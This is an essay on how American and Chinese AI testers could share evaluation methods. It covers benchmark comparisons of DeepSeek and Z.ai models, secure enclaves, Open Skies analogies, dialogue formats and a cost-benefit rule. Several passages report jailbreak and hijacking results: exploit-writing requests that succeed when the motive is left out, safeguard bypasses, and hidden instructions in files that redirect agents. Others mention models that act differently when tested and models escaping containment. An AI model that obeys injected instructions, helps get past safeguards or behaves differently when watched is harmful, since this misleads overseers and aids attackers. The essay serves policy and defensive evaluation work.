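CAISI has downloaded the weights of a series of Chinese models and tested them. Its first evaluation, in 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on nearly all the benchmarks, and the DeepSeek models were much easier to hijack or jailbreak, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. An attacker hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as an email.

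The April 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why outsiders may want their own task sets. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five subjects, which it chose before seeing the results. It ran the model on rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check the set-up. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on five of the benchmarks.

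| Benchmark | Availability of the questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 79 | 63 | 46 |

DeepSeek V4 was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 34 points behind on the private one, PortBench. It may have trained on the public questions, or on problems much like them. But Opus 4.6 also scored 19 points lower on the private test than on the public one, so PortBench may be harder for any model below the very top. DeepSeek cannot easily find out which explanation is right because it does not have PortBench's questions.

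CAISI combined the results of all nine benchmarks and scored DeepSeek V4 at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a task.

CAISI's and DeepSeek's estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 trails the best models are closer than they first appear, differing by about two to five months. CAISI put the model about eight months behind and said that DeepSeek's own data made it look comparable to models only two months old. But DeepSeek wrote in its technical paper that the model is three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The choice of benchmarks could account for much of the difference.

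CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covers safeguards in more detail. Testers gave the model 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. It refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. They then gave it ten tasks that asked it to write exploits step by step, without stating a criminal purpose, and it never refused. CAISI also found that it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

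The two cyber results show that a developer that tested only the malicious requests would conclude that its protections worked, even though an attacker could get the same help by leaving out the motive. Z.ai reported no safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2, so the company may have learned something new from CAISI's published test.

GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than the DeepSeek models of 2025. None of the 31 public attacks CAISI tried on it succeeded, although American closed models held out longer against attacks that a program kept improving. Z.ai may have learned from CAISI's criticism of DeepSeek or worked on the problem independently.

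CAISI also used a prompt that the Chinese company Z.ai had published on a public website. The prompt, used for the mathematics tests, asks the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and its confidence. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it, so CAISI needed the prompt to measure the Chinese model fairly.

CAISI's independence from China makes its results more useful to American officials but less persuasive to Chinese ones. Its remit includes ensuring American "dominance" of international standards, according to NIST, and its reports also compare prices and measure political content. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones in the 2025 evaluation, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, tested later, was heavily censored in Chinese but only lightly in English. A Chinese reader could reasonably see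 these reports as part of a commercial and political contest, much as *Global Times* saw the calls for a slowdown. That would not make the scores wrong, and the UK AISI, though not neutral either, agreed with CAISI that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks.

### How an American test reached Z.ai

Z.ai itself used ExploitBench when it announced GLM-5.3. The model scored 54.4 percent, against 78.0 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to a Reuters report by Baptista and Chen. The company's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), says Z.ai followed the official settings, with all 41 tasks and a limit of 300 rounds of interaction. Z.ai ran the model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and limited it to a short list of websites so that it could not look up answers.

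Z.ai, a Chinese developer, adopted an American testing method, including the task set, grader and rules, without needing permission or meeting anyone. The test gave customers, rivals and governments a score they could compare with those of other models, though it did not prevent the model's public release.

Differences in scoring complicate the comparison. Z.ai tested three revisions and counted a milestone as reached if the model managed it in any of them. If a model had a 30 percent chance of reaching a milestone each time, and the three results were independent, it would get credit about 66 percent of the time under this rule. A tester who averaged the three results would report 30 percent. Even American testers got different numbers for the same model. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent on ExploitBench on July 8, with a margin of 0.9 points, and the joint report with UK AISI gave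 it 24 percent two weeks later. Testers could probably explain such differences in a short conversation about settings and scoring, without revealing anything sensitive.

Despite the two-week delay, Z.ai's tests of its safeguards were apparently less thorough. The company had promised to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. But after the release, Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's protections between 64 and 100 percent of the time, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the attacks, so an independent test would be more convincing, though the result fits CAISI's earlier finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to write exploits.

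CAISI still publishes general methods, although it has reportedly stopped publishing results for frontier models. NIST is inviting public comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much an AI system improves what people can do. Chinese testers can read the draft and apply it to their own models. They could also send comments, which would give American testers feedback in return without a meeting between governments.

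## Ways to share methods while limiting what leaks

American and Chinese testers could compare methods without exchanging their secret tests or opening their models to each other. They could agree on terms and report formats, run harmless tests in parallel, use the same open software, or work through a third country or a scientific body. They could also use closed computer environments that reveal a model's score but not the test questions. None of these options would stop a participant from keeping its best methods to itself, but they differ in how much a dishonest partner could learn.

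### Common terms and report formats

The two countries could begin by agreeing on a list of dangers. An article from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, suggests using the three categories in the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced AI systems, and systemic risks. Testers would need more specific categories, because "misuse" covers both phishing emails and pathogens.

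They would also need a standard form for reporting a test. It could include the model's version, the number of attempts, the token limit, whether the safeguards were on, and how the testers combined repeated attempts. That last detail would have made Z.ai's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 easier to compare with other scores.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that governments may find it easier to agree on protocols that describe outcomes instead of actions. For example, a protocol could require that a model under test cannot reach the internet. Each country would decide how to block access and would not have to describe its own security measures.

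Common terms would clear up much of the confusion over what "safety" means and make published results easier to compare. But a dishonest team could run several batches of attempts and report only the most flattering one. Sending the test plan to the other side in advance would make this harder, although a team could practice privately before sending it.

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* argues that cooperation on civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all grew from narrow, practical measures. This history is a reason to start small, but it doesn't show that a reporting form would lead to anything larger.

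### Parallel tests on harmless tasks

In a parallel test, each country would run the same harmless tasks on its own model and computers. The two teams would keep their scores private and compare only how they ran the test.

The international network of AI safety institutes did something similar when it tested AI agents in July 2025. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the nine participants wanted to learn about testing problems more than about the models, which the report calls only A, B, C and D. The United States did not take part, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which found no later exercise that the network had published.

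One part of the exercise used 158 tasks, half about fraud and half about leaks of private information. Most came from public benchmarks. In some, a user asked the agent to do something harmful. In others, the user asked for an ordinary job, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send away private data or money. The agents' tools were simulated, so nobody could lose anything. An agent that refused the ordinary job failed the task, so a model could not score well by refusing everything.

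Two other models graded the agents. People then checked the grading, and the teams counted how often the people and the models disagreed. American and Chinese testers could usefully compare their disagreement rates. In an invented example, the American grader disagrees with people on 8 of the 158 tasks, about 5 percent, and the Chinese grader on 30, about 19 percent. The Chinese team would want to know how the Americans instruct their grader, and the answer would reveal little about what any American model can do.

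Harmless tasks could also help with harder problems. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Sheehan, at a Brookings event in October, named two subjects for technical exchanges: testing models that behave differently once they recognise a test, and building isolated environments that models can't escape. Testers could practise containment by placing a worthless file just outside the environment and checking whether the model reaches it.

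This design doesn't involve attack programs, weapons knowledge or access to the other side's model, so it removes most of the problems with secrecy and export law. Its main weakness is that the lessons may not apply to dangerous subjects. A grader that reliably spots fraud may still miss a subtle error in a laboratory protocol, and biology seems to be where Chinese testers most need better methods.

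### Shared software and go-betweens

Parallel tests are easier to compare if both teams use the same software. They could use Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Project Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Singapore used Project Moonshot to run the fraud and privacy tests. Bucknall and colleagues think that general frameworks like these probably don't expose sensitive information about a country's infrastructure. A partner could still hide a backdoor in jointly written code, so each country should have its own engineers check a fixed version and run that version.

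They also see less risk in cooperating on tests of monitoring systems than on tests of the models themselves. Monitoring systems are software that watches a model and raises an alarm when it misbehaves. Better tests of these systems would help a developer notice an escape but would do little to make the model more capable. Shared software cannot replace conversation, though, because a team also needs to know which tasks to choose and when to distrust a score.

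A third country could gather and share advice on testing. Singapore is an obvious candidate, since its institute led the fraud and privacy tests and an earlier exercise in ten languages. It could ask the United States and China the same questions about testing and circulate a summary without attributing the answers. But if only those two countries contributed, each would know that anything it had not written came from the other. Singapore would have to include answers from several other countries, so that readers could no longer use a piece of advice to infer something about one country's models.

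A trusted third party could also run the evaluation. *TRUCE* (2024) describes giving it both the model and the test questions, so that the developer and the tester never see each other's material. But both have to trust the third party completely, and a computer that held an American model and a Chinese test, or the reverse, would be an attractive target for spies. American export rules also still apply when a third country passes on controlled technology.

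A scientific body would be better suited to giving general advice. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, told China Daily that the original idea was to build "a shared evidence base" for decisions about AI. A similar group could collect testing advice from many countries, test it on open-weight models and publish what worked. Neither government would need to take the other's word. But publication would take months, and a group that relied on public material would miss much of the unpublished experience that makes meetings worthwhile.

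### Tests that reveal a score but not the questions

Computer scientists have tried to replace the trusted third party with a machine. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner cannot read what is inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how a tester and a developer who distrust each other could use one:

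1. The enclave starts up and produces a signed statement of exactly which software it is running. Both sides check the statement against software they have already inspected.
2. The developer sends its model in encrypted form, and the tester sends the questions and the grading program in the same way.
3. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test and releases one overall result.
4. It also publishes a signed record that ties the result to digital fingerprints of the model and the test. If the developer later offers customers a different model, its fingerprint will not match.

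In a trial with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the enclave worked but produced only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed model scored 51 percent on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed version on the graphics chip scored 59 percent. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves on graphics chips to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use.

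Other trials have used such chips. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a pilot with staff from the British institute and Anthropic that ran biology questions on an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of a private model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports that the questions came from a private part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and that the enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. Singapore's institute then ran a second test with its own unreleased questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

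Everyone who uses an enclave has to trust the company that made the hardware, which would be harder for American and Chinese partners than it was for these ones. The Google test used an American chip in an American company's cloud, and a Chinese developer might reasonably fear a hidden way in, as Pakistani officials did with American nuclear locks. Running the test on both American and Chinese hardware would make the result more trustworthy, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that it would also weaken secrecy, because a single broken enclave could leak the model and the questions.

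Enclaves have known weaknesses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that an attacker can learn about the protected data by measuring a chip's power use or timing. If someone breaks an encryption method built into the chip, the owner has to replace the hardware. The largest models also need to be spread over several graphics chips, which an enclave could not yet do in 2025.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that does not need hardware both sides trust. Taps on every cable into and out of a data centre would record a fingerprint of everything that passes, and an inspector could later ask to have the data behind any fingerprint checked in a separate secure facility. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for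 a few months. The system is meant to check compliance with future international agreements, so it is far more than an exchange of general methods would need.

Even a perfect enclave wouldn't teach anyone how to write a better test, because a Chinese developer would learn its model's score on an American test but not how the Americans had designed it. The American tester couldn't tell from a single score whether the model lacked the skill or the grader made a mistake. Letting the tester read the model's answers would solve this but could provide material for distillation. The enclave would also have to limit the number of runs, or a developer could test every new version and use the scores to guide its work. Enclaves are therefore most useful for the dangerous question sets that nobody should exchange.

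### How the Open Skies Treaty limited detail

Governments have agreed before to limit how much detail they can observe. The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) let countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to observe military forces. It limited the ground resolution of each type of sensor, which is the smallest distance between two objects at which an observer can tell them apart. The limit was 30 centimetres for cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared devices and 3 metres for radar. Observers could still identify artillery, fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* (2021), but they could not use a sharper camera to study finer details.

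Other rules made the limit hard to evade, and an agreement on AI testing could include similar ones:

| Rule in the treaty | Possible rule for AI testing |
|---|---|
| Cameras no sharper than 30 centimetres | Scores only in bands of 20 percentage points |
| Only sensors that every member can buy | Only testing software that anyone can download |
| Covers over the sensors on the way to and from an observation flight | No questions about models, prompts or tasks outside the agreed agenda |
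| A joint commission to consider new or better sensors | A joint committee to approve new subjects |

Under the first rule, Kimi K3's 32 percent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2's 24 percent would both appear as "20 to 40". A reader would learn roughly how capable the models were but not which was better.

The comparison is limited because an inspector can examine a camera before the aircraft takes off, but nobody can measure in advance how much a spoken answer will reveal. Testers could prevent many accidental disclosures by writing their answers beforehand and having officials clear them, but this would remove some of the spontaneity that makes a conversation more useful than a published paper.

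The treaty also shows that information can be worth exchanging even if some participants could get it elsewhere. Satellites could provide the same or better pictures, but not every member had satellites, and the treaty was also meant to build confidence and familiarity. American and Chinese testers might likewise gain from discussing methods that are already public.

The agreed limits did not protect the treaty from political disputes. The United States left in November 2020 over concerns about Russian compliance, including restrictions on access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021). Russia's withdrawal took effect in December 2021 (Graef, *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*). An exchange of testing methods would not require access to either country's territory, so it would avoid that dispute, but either country could still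 withdraw.

### Who would meet, and how often

Proposals for regular talks differ mainly in how much they would include besides comparing methods. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want frequent contact between technical experts in the main government agencies, with senior officials present to provide authority. The subjects would include AI errors that could damage critical infrastructure and ways to make open-source models more secure, but the Americans would not press China to stop releasing such models. This design fits an exchange of testing methods best and keeps chips off the agenda, but it does not particularly protect the talks from a political crisis.

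*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a broader, standing dialogue with four jobs: agreeing on definitions, routinely sharing information about risks and domestic rules, setting procedures for incident warnings, and reviewing incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that included technical officials and people from industry. Testing methods would fit under routine sharing. They would also come up in reviews, since officials who discuss how a model escaped will soon ask how its developer had tested the environment.

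*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, an earlier IAPS proposal by Elmgren and Koh, suggests who might run the incident channel that the two governments have since agreed to set up. The State Department would lead on the American side with CAISI's support, and China's foreign ministry would work with the internet regulator. This would bring together people with authority and people with technical knowledge. However, the Chinese regulator has mostly tested the content of models' outputs, so it would need help from a body such as Shanghai AI Laboratory. The participants would also talk regularly outside emergencies. The existing telephone link between the two defence ministries is a poor substitute because calls require 48 hours' notice.

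Godek and Elmgren draw on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met for more than 25 years to discuss how their ships and aircraft can avoid dangerous encounters. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) describes the agreement's working group as a forum for "discussions between operators". An AI exchange would similarly be a forum for testers. The latest known meeting under the agreement took place in Honolulu on May 28 and 29, 2026. The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety* reports that the officers reviewed how both sides had applied the agreed rules for encounters since their 2025 meeting.

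The maritime talks have a mixed record. The South China Morning Post reported that they stopped in 2022 over high-level American contacts with Taiwan. Clark's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety* dates the last meeting before the break to December 2021 and the first one after it to April 2024. If talks on AI testing stopped for the same 28 months, developers would release several generations of models in that time, and much of the testers' shared knowledge would be out of date.

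Elmgren and Koh would put their channel in civilian agencies because political shocks may disrupt military channels more easily. That might help, but civilian talks are vulnerable too. Kimmel points out that after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended climate talks as well as military ones.

In the newsletter ChinaTalk, Kimmel proposes a working group that would start with easy exchanges of information on one or two subjects and, if those went well, move on to closer technical cooperation. The American government would also ask companies and researchers to comment publicly on what to discuss. To find good subjects, Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six people from unofficial AI dialogues, to rate twelve topics. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear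 risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about almost every topic. The poll is tiny and drew mostly on Kimmel's own contacts, but it suggests that people who have negotiated with China expect less progress than those who study AI safety.

Kimmel's combined ranking of feasibility and importance also put help with weapons, biosecurity controls and non-state actors near the top. Secrecy around weapons tests would limit a first stage on these subjects to little more than definitions and reporting. Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested an easier start, in which the two sides would discuss limited information about incidents, some of it already public. China Daily reported this as "selective sharing." OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of how their models got out of test environments would be suitable.

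The proposals are compatible. A working group could start with one public incident, include the mix of officials and experts that Brookings recommends, and later become part of a standing dialogue. But a group that starts small may never get past exchanging material already available to both sides if each stage needs new political approval.

### A rule for deciding what to share

Whoever meets will need a way to decide what to share. A simple rule is to share information when the harm it is expected to prevent is greater than the harm expected from leakage. Leakage here includes a partner using the information to build a stronger model or passing it to someone else.

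Officials should share a method if the harm they expect it to prevent is greater than the damage they expect from a leak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sharing an American method would cut the chance of a serious attack by 0.5 percentage points, and that officials value the harm from the attack at 100. The expected harm prevented is 0.005 × 100, or 0.5. If there is a 10 percent chance of a leak that would do damage of 3, the expected damage is 0.1 × 3, or 0.3, so they should share the method. If the chance of a leak is 60 percent, the expected damage is 1.8, and they should not. The decision changes when the chance of a leak is about 17 percent.

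Changing the other guesses can also reverse the decision:

| Change from the first example | Expected harm avoided | Expected cost of a leak | Share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.3 | Yes |
| The chance of a leak is 60 percent, not 10 | 0.5 | 1.8 | No |
| The method cuts the chance of harm by 0.2 points, not 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | No |
| A leak costs 6, not 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | No |
| The harm is valued at 1,000, and the chance of a leak is 60 percent | 5 | 1.8 | Yes |

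Officials should be especially careful when estimating the reduction in harm, because a method does nothing if the developer ignores it. Suppose the cut of 0.5 points assumes that the advice works, but the chance of that is only 24 percent. The expected reduction is then 0.12 points, and officials should keep the method to themselves even if the chance of a leak is only 10 percent.

Even if sharing a method passes the test, officials should compare several versions of the information before deciding how much to share. In the first example, sharing the full method gives a net gain of 0.2. A more general description might have a smaller benefit, say 0.4, but only a 2 percent chance of a leak with a harm of 3. Its net gain would be 0.34, so the officials should share the description and withhold the details.

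The rule gives clear answers for some kinds of information without any numbers:

- **A list of dangers.** The benefit is small, but if the list is already public the cost is almost zero, so the countries should share it. A danger that only one government knows about needs a separate decision.
- **A method for reporting uncertainty.** It would make test results easier to interpret, and developers can already find such methods in published papers, so sharing it costs little.
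- **An elicitation recipe.** The benefit could be large, because a tester might discover that a model is more dangerous than it seemed. But a developer can use the same recipe to improve a product, so the chance of leakage is close to certain. Testers should withhold it unless it is already widely known.
- **A weapons-related question set.** A leak could help people cause mass deaths, and a developer could train on the questions. Even a small chance of a leak is too high. A closed environment might let a partner's model take the test, but only once both governments trust the hardware.

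Practical advice on test design is harder to judge, since sharing it may do moderate good and moderate harm. Officials can check whether the information is already public, and engineers can estimate how long a rival would need to discover it. They have much less evidence about whether a foreign developer would use the advice, or whether using it would prevent an attack. How heavily each government weighs a harm is a political choice, and Chinese officials would weigh the harms differently.

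When the estimated benefit and harm of sharing a method are close, officials have a reason to wait, because they can share it later but cannot take it back. But waiting can also do harm if developers release dangerous models in the meantime. The two governments could start with methods that would do little damage if they leaked, then check after six months whether any developer had changed a test because of them. If none had, officials would have a reason to lower their estimate of the benefit before sharing anything more sensitive.
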